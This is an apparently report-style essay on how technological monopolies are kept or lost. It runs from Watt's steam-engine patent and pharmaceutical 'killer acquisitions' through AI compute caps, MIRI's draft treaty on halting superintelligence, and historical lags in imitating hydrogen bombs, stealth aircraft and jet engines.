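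Cornwall's copper and tin mines were the first important market for Watt's engine because they had to bring in coal by sea. According to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001), Boulton and Watt charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. The best Newcomen engine could lift about 9.5 million pounds of water by one foot on a bushel of coal, while Watt's mature design could lift 26 million, so a Watt engine needed about 36 bushels for work that took a Newcomen engine 100. The mine paid Boulton and Watt the price of 21 of the bushels it saved and kept the savings on the other 42 or so.

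Boulton and Watt's patent on the separate condenser was broad enough to obstruct other inventors. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, but it also needed a separate condenser. Nuvolari says that Boulton and Watt refused to license their patent to engineers who had made improvements of their own. Some mines installed engines that infringed the patent, and after a long legal battle Boulton and Watt won a complete victory in 1799. The patent expired the next year, and Cornish mines stopped ordering from them.

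Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt's patent delayed high-pressure engines by about 16 years. These engines, which later made railways possible, use steam pressure to drive the piston, while Watt's relied on a vacuum. William Murdoch, who worked for Boulton and Watt, had developed a version in the early 1780s, but the firm stopped him from taking it further. Boldrin and Levine also note that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year afterwards. The growth rate rose less sharply. They estimate total horsepower at 5,000 in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 100,000 in 1815, which is growth of about 5 per cent a year before 1800 and 7 per cent after.

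In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, Selgin and Turner (2011) attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that high-pressure steam was too dangerous. They suggest the patent may even have hastened the new engine by giving Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, a reason to invent around it. An engine that releases its steam into the air needs no condenser. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, Trevithick mentioned his idea in 1796 while giving evidence in the lawsuits over Watt's patent. He took out his own patent in 1802. These dates fit both theories, since Trevithick may have been working around Watt's patent or waiting for it to expire.

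Other evidence weakens the case against Watt. *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (Bottomley 2021) uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt went to court reluctantly and were ultimately willing to license the condenser. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen 2009) points out that Lancashire continued to prefer low-pressure engines after 1800, although people already knew that high-pressure engines used less fuel. Watt's patent had expired by then, so it cannot explain that choice.

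Watt's patent probably held back engines that improved on his condenser, such as Hornblower's, but it is much less clear that it held back high-pressure steam. Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, doubts that the patent delayed the industrial revolution, citing an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's improved engine. But that estimate measures what Watt's engine had contributed by 1800, so it is weak evidence of what better engines might have contributed later.

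Cornish engineers made faster progress after the patent expired, partly by sharing what they learned. From 1811, mine managers published a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine. Trevithick let anyone copy the high-pressure pumping engine he built in Cornwall around that time. The average amount of water Cornish engines lifted per bushel of coal nearly doubled between 1821 and 1844.

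Watt's monopoly lasted 31 years, and 17 of those years came from a special act of Parliament.

### What firms rely on

In most industries, firms rely more on secrecy and on being first than on patents. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey answered by managers at 1,478 American industrial laboratories, who estimated what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected. For new products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50 per cent, while patents scored lowest of the main methods. Patents did better in drugs and medical equipment, where they protected more than half of new products.

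Cohen and colleagues also asked why firms had chosen not to patent a recent invention. The most common reason was that competitors could legally invent around the patent. For 24 per cent, the main reason was how much they would have to disclose. One chemical company executive worried that a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

By 1994, secrecy had become much more important than it was in the 1983 survey by Levin and colleagues. It ranked among the top two ways of protecting new products in none of 33 comparable industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change. In a matching Japanese survey, managers rated secrecy the least effective method, so the American results may not apply elsewhere. The scores also count innovations without weighing their value, though a firm that patents a tenth of its inventions may make most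 of its money from that tenth.

Firms often use patents to obstruct rivals as well as to protect their own products. Chemical companies patent substitutes for their products to stop others from making those substitutes. In semiconductors, where one product may depend on patents from many companies, firms use patents mainly to force rivals to negotiate. AI is more like semiconductors in this respect. Google has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, but it also published the design in 2017 and is not known to have sued the many competitors that use it.

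### Buying a rival's project to end it

A firm without a legal right to stop a competitor may be able to buy the competitor instead. Suppose a drug company earns 100 from an existing drug, and a start-up is developing a similar one. If the start-up succeeds, it will make a profit of 40 and the drug company's earnings will fall to 50. The drug company could buy the project for 45. Finishing it would cost another 20 but raise the company's total earnings only to 110, because the new drug would take most of its sales from the old one, so the company would do better to drop the project.

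| Established company's choice | What it is left with |
|---|---|
| Let the start-up compete | 50 |
| Buy the project and finish it | 45 |
| Buy the project and end it | **55** |

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) used data on drug development to look for companies that bought projects in order to end them. Companies were less likely to continue an acquired project if it overlapped with their existing products, especially if they faced little competition or their patents had a long time left. The development rate for overlapping projects was 23.4 per cent lower, and Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that the buyers were using the technology in similar drugs or keeping most of the inventors. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of drug-company acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were meant to end the project. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that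 a disproportionate number of these deals were just small enough to avoid antitrust review.

Buying out challengers becomes expensive if they keep appearing. In the example, buying a second project for 45 would leave the company with only 10, and high prices would encourage more founders to start similar projects. Buyouts also work only when owners are willing to sell. A foreign government determined to have its own AI industry would probably refuse, as China did when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus.

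### When AT&T had to open its patents

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. In 1949 the US government sued to separate the two. The case ended in 1956 with a decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric but made it license all its existing patents without royalties. There were nearly 8,000 of these, including patents on the transistor.

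*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) uses later patents that cited Bell's to measure how much others built on its inventions. Over the first five years, citations to the patents covered by the decree rose by about 17 per cent relative to similar patents it did not cover. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase. Citations did not increase in telephone equipment, where access to the technology did little for challengers because AT&T still controlled the main customer.

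### Non-compete agreements and regional growth

A non-compete agreement bars employees from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce these agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because engineers could take what they knew to new firms.

The two regions differ in many other ways, so a change in Michigan's law provides a better test. In 1985 the state began allowing non-competes, apparently because legislators had accidentally repealed an old ban. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed employers about 8 per cent less often, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce the agreements. Marx, Fleming and another colleague later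 found that the change also drove inventors to leave Michigan for those states. A firm can keep its staff from local rivals for a while, but its region may lose talent as a result.

Even a short delay in an employee's move to a competitor may be valuable in AI, because knowledge of current methods goes out of date quickly. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, who received their salaries during that period.

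### Software tied to one maker's chips

Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, lets programmers use the company's graphics chips for general computing. CUDA is free but officially runs only on Nvidia chips. Researchers have since written a large amount of software for it, and a company that switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retest its own code. Nvidia's licence also forbids users to reverse-engineer CUDA's output to run it on other companies' chips.

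This barrier is much higher for small customers than for large ones. Suppose converting the software costs $50 million and a rival's chips are 20 per cent cheaper. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips would need 25 years to recover the cost, but one that spends $5 billion a year would need only 18 days. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. AI systems that write code should also make conversion cheaper, so CUDA will probably become a weaker barrier even if Nvidia's chips remain the best.

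### Terms that forbid building a competitor

The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. These terms are meant partly to prevent distillation, but they do not bind someone who never agreed to them. In 2023 researchers trained a model called Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Copyright gives the companies little further protection, because American law generally does not protect text without a human author.

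A company that breaks the terms may lose its account or be sued. Those risks are serious for an American start-up with investors and assets in the United States but weaker for a company in China that uses false accounts, so the terms restrain domestic challengers more than foreign ones.

Contracts can also tie a developer to one supplier. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a case in which users say Microsoft undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send their other claims to arbitration. Microsoft had already loosened the arrangement in 2025, as OpenAI's need for compute grew.

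### Agreements among leading laboratories

Several leading companies could exclude others more effectively together than one could alone, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development to improve safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes subscriptions less valuable.

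According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down on their own or asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. To win, they would have to prove that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety discussions, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work need not wait for one.

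A slowdown that binds only the leaders gives everyone else time to catch up, so it is not technology denial. It would become denial if the leaders also agreed to keep others from catching up, for example by pressing chipmakers not to supply rivals. In the United States, antitrust law would make such an agreement among companies risky. A government could remove that obstacle by exempting the companies or by licensing only them to train frontier models.

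### Exclusion with and without the state

A company is unlikely to keep competitors out for long without help from a state. Patents and contracts do little to exclude competitors unless courts enforce them, and competitors can lawfully imitate trade secrets and standards. A company can still stay ahead by improving faster than its competitors, but only for as long as it keeps doing so. The state can also take away the protection it grants, as it did when it made AT&T license its patents.

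State support can greatly strengthen a firm's power to exclude rivals, as it did in the early radio industry. In 1919 the US Navy persuaded General Electric not to sell its best transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company, which the Navy did not want to dominate long-distance radio. General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. RCA's charter limited foreign ownership to 20 per cent. RCA collected the main radio patents of several large companies, so rivals could hardly build a modern radio without its permission. Langlois calls RCA a patent pool created by the government and argues that it slowed innovation in radio.

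AT&T also benefited from its usefulness to the state. The Defense Department opposed breaking up the company in the 1950s, when AT&T was managing a nuclear weapons laboratory and building missile systems. Western Electric stayed part of AT&T, which kept its telephone monopoly until the 1980s.

Neither alliance was permanent. The government sued RCA in 1930, made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares in it two years later, and eventually broke up AT&T. A state and a leading firm can also have conflicting interests while they are still allies. American chip controls are meant to hold China back, but they also push Chinese programmers away from CUDA, which Nvidia wants them to keep using.

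A state that depended on one company's AI for its army, police and administration would have a much stronger reason to protect that company than the Navy had to protect RCA. It could extend the company's patents, exempt it from antitrust law and make competing research a crime. Officials might find it hard to reverse these decisions if the company's systems did much of the government's work. To stop foreign developers, the state would also have to cut off their supply of chips or coerce their governments.

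## Restricting computers to prevent unauthorised AI development

Cutting off a developer's supply of new chips doesn't affect the computers people already own. To keep challengers from developing AI on those computers, a government would have to control how people use them, which is hard because an ordinary computer can run any program.

### The general-purpose computer

A computer's processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number. Every program is a long sequence of these instructions, whether it edits text or trains an AI model. An engineer can't remove the instructions that one unwanted program uses, because other programs use them too. The computer also can't reliably recognise a forbidden program by examining it before running it. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it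 will ever finish. Later mathematicians extended this result to almost any question about what a program will do.

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow (2011) predicted a century of conflict over restricting computers. He argues that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except a prohibited one, just as nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers making a getaway. Cars are different, because a legislature can ban hands-free phones from them and they still work.

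Doctorow points out that a locked device, such as a games console, is still a complete computer with added software that blocks unapproved programs, even if its maker seems to have built a more limited machine. He calls it "a fully functional computer with spyware on it". A ban on one program therefore tends to give someone other than the owner control of the whole machine. He mentions human rights activists who worried that repressive governments would refuse to approve any operating system that did not spy on its users.

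### Copy protection and encryption controls

Doctorow's main evidence is copy protection. Early software companies sold programs on disks with deliberate defects, or made customers plug in a special device. Skilled programmers removed the checks and passed on copies that anyone could run. After a 1996 treaty, governments made it illegal to break such protection or tell others how, but copying kept getting easier. Sony later put hidden software on six million music CDs to stop people from copying them.

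One expert can defeat copy protection for everybody. Locks work better when each user has to break them separately, as on consoles and iPhones, where most owners run only approved software. AI resembles both cases. Breaking the lock on one computer would not help much with a training run that needs thousands, but once someone has trained a model, others can copy it as easily as a film.

The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s because it feared losing the ability to read messages. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* recounts how it treated the software as a munition and controlled its export. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* describes how the National Security Agency also tried to introduce the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys. Encryption spread anyway, and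 PGP, an email encryption program released by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann in 1991, soon reached other countries over the internet. According to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, the Clinton administration had relaxed the export controls and stopped pushing for domestic controls by about 2000.

This outcome supports Doctorow less than it seems to. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the government gave up its plan to hold keys mainly because industry warned that the plan would limit American technology companies' growth abroad. A government that cared less about exports might have kept the plan.

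Controls on powerful computers were hard to sustain because ordinary machines kept improving. In August 2000, exporting a computer to countries like Russia and China required a licence if it could perform more than 28,000 million operations per second, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that the government raised the limit to 190,000 million in January 2002. Officials had relaxed earlier limits because they believed the machines had become too widely available to control, according to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000). A single modern AI chip can perform thousands of times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit.

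### Why AI training seemed easier to control

If a government can limit how much calculation anyone does, it doesn't need to recognise a forbidden program. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers the supply chain for these chips more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, in which each export-controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

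Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have estimated how easily intelligence agencies could find them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect agencies to find sites with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips easily, and probably sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

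The first training thresholds only required developers to tell officials what they were doing or take extra precautions. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

### MIRI's draft agreement

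Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide cap instead. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all mental work, until developers could build it safely. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

The United States and China would initially form an executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system. Other countries could join, but the council could amend the agreement without their consent.

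| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

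The main cap on training computation is below what developers already use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3×10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low partly because better methods will make models trained at that level more capable.

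The agreement would also limit unregistered hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size takes about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them, and inspectors would have to certify the destruction of broken ones.

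Officials would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. Rules for chipmaking equipment would be tighter because a country could keep using it to make chips for years after leaving the agreement. The council could also limit how many chips the world made each year.

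Inside the declared facilities, monitors would check that chips were running existing models and not training banned ones. They could use cameras, on-site inspections, and measurements of electricity and network traffic, much as nuclear inspectors do. Devices built into the chips might eventually report where the chips were or what they were doing, and could let the council switch them off remotely. If monitors couldn't verify how a facility was using its chips, the chips would have to stay off.

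Some of this technology doesn't exist yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, find no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. But they give their lowest rating to monitoring through the chips themselves, meaning it has no working prototypes or important details remain undefined. Scher and colleagues expect that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

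Research restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across many separate sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. National agencies would enforce the rules, while American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

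A country suspected of developing superintelligence could face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware, whether or not it had joined the agreement. The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave after a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. These exit terms are much stricter than those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea announced it was leaving without having to give up its reactors.

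### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such restrictions. Some obstacles are reversible, such as a rival's refusal to admit inspectors, but others are much harder to undo. Governments might not be able to find chips that have spread to many owners, and they cannot make researchers forget a better training method.

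The hardest case would be a dangerous model that someone had already trained. A few chips could run it, so inspectors would have to monitor far smaller clusters. Its developer also could not prove to other governments that every copy had been deleted. Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now. He recommends that small customers rent computing over the internet instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stays in a few places.

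A compute cap also weakens as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. The lower figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models from 2023 to 2025. Averaging the same data differently gives 16, and the post's forecast for the following year is about 20, with a likely range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

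Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^24 operations to train, exactly the draft agreement's cap. A consumer chip that does about 3×10^21 operations in a year would need about 333 years. If better methods divide the required compute by *r* every year, the chip can do the job in one year after *t* years, where

*r*^*t* = 333, so *t* = log 333 / log *r*.

At a factor of 3 a year, *t* is about 5.3 years, and at a factor of 60 a year it is about 1.4 years. For the largest unregistered cluster, which can do about 5×10^23 operations in a year, the same calculation starts with a gap of only a factor of two.

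| Yearly fall in required compute | Until one consumer chip could do the training in a year | Until 16 H100s could |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 14 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 times | 5.3 years | 8 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 4 months |
| 60 times | 1.4 years | 2 months |

The table includes the slowest rate because progress on small machines may lag behind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023, a period for which an earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold. At small scales, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the remaining gain seems to come from methods that save more as training runs get bigger, so people with one chip would not get the full benefit.

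The faster dates call for caution for other reasons too. The estimates describe how quickly developers match what a larger model can already do. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including the outputs of larger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained on such outputs, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent as much training compute. If a ban stopped everyone from training the larger model, developers would not have its outputs to learn from. A consumer chip might also have too little memory for the training. On the other hand, the consumer-chip example assumes that these chips never get faster and that nobody uses more than one.

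### What a lasting ban would have to cover

A government could respond by lowering the thresholds as methods improved. If the required compute fell by a factor of 3 every year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Each reduction would require officials to look for smaller machines, which more people own.

Scher and colleagues generally dislike restricting research, but they propose doing so here because a compute cap alone would leave developers free to increase AI's abilities through better methods. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate they cite, and another type of AI might need far less compute from the start.

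If some progress continued, even an effective research ban would only delay unauthorised AI development. With a yearly improvement of 10 per cent, the consumer chip in the example would catch up in about 61 years, and with 1 per cent it would take about 580. To prevent such development permanently, a ban would need to stop progress almost completely or extend to personal computers.

Governments have restricted research before. An American law made atomic data secret from the moment it was created, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the further example of a ban on publishing information about diplomatic codes. But nuclear weapons research eventually requires uranium or plutonium, whereas a few people with ordinary computers might make progress on AI methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about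 5,000 research staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Tracking researchers would be much less useful if AI systems did the research themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence, so the agreement they proposed would let people keep running those models. Models have improved a lot since then, and a regime introduced today might have to restrict what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

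If training became possible on home computers, the government would again face Doctorow's problem of stopping people from running one kind of program on machines they use for everything else. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, and give the technology for monitoring them a low readiness rating. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would work and consider it morally undesirable.

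A ruler with few scruples who controlled all chip manufacturing could try to prevent unauthorised AI development by requiring locks in every new computer and waiting for the old ones to wear out. The locks would not have to stop every expert if monitors could find the few who broke them. But this would require close surveillance of private computing, and a single developer who succeeded could still share a finished model with others.

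### Preventing catastrophe or excluding challengers

Proponents of the agreement fear that, without it, developers will lose control of superintelligence and it will kill everyone. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues want worldwide enforcement because they estimate that China's leading company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused.

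The plan is suppression, because it would also stop the American and Chinese governments from training more capable models. But the same system could be used for hoarding. Its operators would know where almost every large group of AI chips was, decide which research was legal and perhaps be able to switch chips off remotely. If the two council members agreed to exempt their own project, they could keep advancing while everyone else remained restricted. Companies and opposition parties in both countries would be barred from competing, just as foreign governments would.

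Belfield's earlier proposal shows how close the two can be. He suggests an international agency to certify national AI regulation, and a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without certification. The United States and its allies could then train frontier models in a joint project. Belfield intends the benefits to be widely shared and thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than leaving development to large companies. Still, the allies would have the most advanced AI, and outsiders would depend on them for chips.

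Scher and colleagues accept that others could misuse their system for authoritarian purposes, but consider the present course more dangerous. They expect that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand government authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusion.

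The proposed safeguards include shared control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them. A state that attacked another's AI hardware would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that would need regular approval from several countries to keep working, and switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters. These measures would make it harder for either country to break away, but would not protect smaller countries if the two colluded.

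The veto has a similar weakness. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both council members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also stop the council from condemning that member's military action or lifting the restrictions once the danger had passed. An expiry date would force the members to agree again if they wanted the restrictions to continue, although the nuclear treaty, which originally had a 25-year term, was extended indefinitely.

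The strongest safeguard is that the United States and China would each watch the other and could refuse its demands. If one power took over the system, that safeguard would disappear, but that power could still use the chip registers, research bans and remote switches.

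## How long technological leads last

The controls described so far may only slow a challenger down. To keep a monopoly permanently, the holder must also renew its lead before challengers catch up. How long a lead lasts depends partly on how one measures it.

### Three measures of a lead

Time to first imitation is how long it takes, after the leader has a technology, for someone else to get their own version. The Soviet Union took four years to imitate the American atomic bomb. Time to wide adoption is how long it takes for most potential users to have the technology. That has not happened with the bomb after more than eighty years. The lag behind a moving leader is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Soviet chipmakers stayed years behind even though they kept copying Western products.

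A monopoly on a technology that hardly changes ends with the first imitation. When the technology keeps improving, a challenger can copy every version without catching up, so how far the challenger lags behind matters more than when the first copy appears. For a ruler who fears many small challengers, the time to wide adoption matters most.

### How soon companies copy one another

The economist Edwin Mansfield made the first systematic measurements of imitation. His *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study of 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the original firms estimated what it would take to imitate the other 14. On average, an imitator needed about 65 per cent of the innovator's money and 70 per cent of its time. Rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products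 within four years.

Imitation time and cost varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. Often the innovator had developed similar products and gained know-how that its patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily acquire.

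Rivals may also start work on a competing version before a product is on sale. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield 1985) used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Suppose a company develops a product in five years and an imitator needs 70 per cent as long, or three and a half years. If the imitator waits for the launch, the company has the market to itself for three and a half years. If the imitator hears about the project and starts two years before the launch, the company has only a year and a half.

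These firms' competitors had similar staff, equipment and suppliers, and nobody was trying to cut the imitators off from all of those. Mansfield's figures therefore suggest how long a lead lasts when little is done to keep rivals from getting the technology.

### How long technologies take to spread

Mansfield found that important new techniques usually took more than ten years to spread to all the major firms in the American coal, steel, railway and brewing industries, even though the firms could buy the equipment.

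The differences between countries are larger. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, were among the slowest, with a mean lag of 130 years, according to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018).

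These figures are poor evidence that technology denial works. Many countries adopted machines late because they lacked money, skilled workers or customers, and Britain's export ban on textile machinery ended long before the 130 years had passed.

The date a country adopts a technology also doesn't show how much the country uses it. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. The same could happen with AI. A country might have a model as good as the leader's but only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies.

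### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, which can release hundreds of times as much energy. In the usual two-stage design, radiation from the atomic explosion compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel.

| Country | First atomic test | First successful full-scale test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | Time behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
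| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14.6 years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 15.8 years |

The American lead was therefore three years, but it shrinks or disappears when measured by other milestones. The 1952 device was the size of a small building and used liquid fuel that needed a refrigeration plant, so no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union also dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States did, although the United States already had hydrogen bombs in its stockpile.

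China first tested a hydrogen bomb almost 15 years after the United States, but less than three years after its own first atomic bomb. France took more than eight years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, partly because its physicists struggled to find the right design. Most of China's delay came from the late start of its nuclear program, so the 15-year gap overstates the time needed to work out a hydrogen bomb.

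### Stealth aircraft and jet engines

The United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, for 34 years. Its first, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and the first comparable foreign aircraft, China's J-20 fighter, followed in 2017.

Most of this lead had causes other than secrecy. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published some of the essential mathematics in 1962, and engineers at the American company Lockheed used a translation to calculate how an aircraft's edges would reflect radar. The Soviet Union did not build the aircraft itself, which would also have required suitable computers, special materials, very precise manufacturing and the money to combine them. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia could afford little new military aircraft development in the following decade, so part of the American lead came from the weakness of its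 main rival.

Early jet engines were easier to copy because they were simpler. Britain sold the Soviet Union dozens of Rolls-Royce jet engines in 1946 and 1947. Soviet factories copied one model for the MiG-15 fighter, which was fighting American jets over Korea by late 1950.

China has had far more trouble with modern engines. It began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, yet the first J-20 fighters still used Russian engines three decades later. The gas inside a modern engine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, which survive because they have fine cooling channels and are often made from a single metal crystal. A rival can take a blade apart and measure it and still not know how to cast thousands of reliable ones.

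### Whether complexity makes imitation harder

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that growing complexity has made weapons much harder to imitate. They write that combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. Engineers learn to solve these problems through long experience with similar machines, which spies can't easily steal.

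Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapon. The British battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, and Germany commissioned its first comparable ship less than three years later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China had access to world markets, modern computers and stolen American data, but its own stealth fighter, the J-20, took another 12 years to enter service, and they conclude that it was still inferior.

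Two cases can't establish a general trend, and China may not have wanted an exact copy of the F-22. Since 2019, China has also fitted its own engines to the J-20, and in December 2024 it flew two new types of tailless combat aircraft. Gilli and Gilli are more convincing about how much time and money it takes to imitate a complex weapon than about whether a rich and persistent rival will eventually succeed.

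### What separates short leads from long ones

The longest leads involve products that are hard to make even after the principle is known. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) names stealth aircraft and EUV lithography as the strongest examples of leads lasting decades, and attributes these leads to industrial capacity, large investments and tacit manufacturing knowledge. AI methods, by contrast, spread through papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers.

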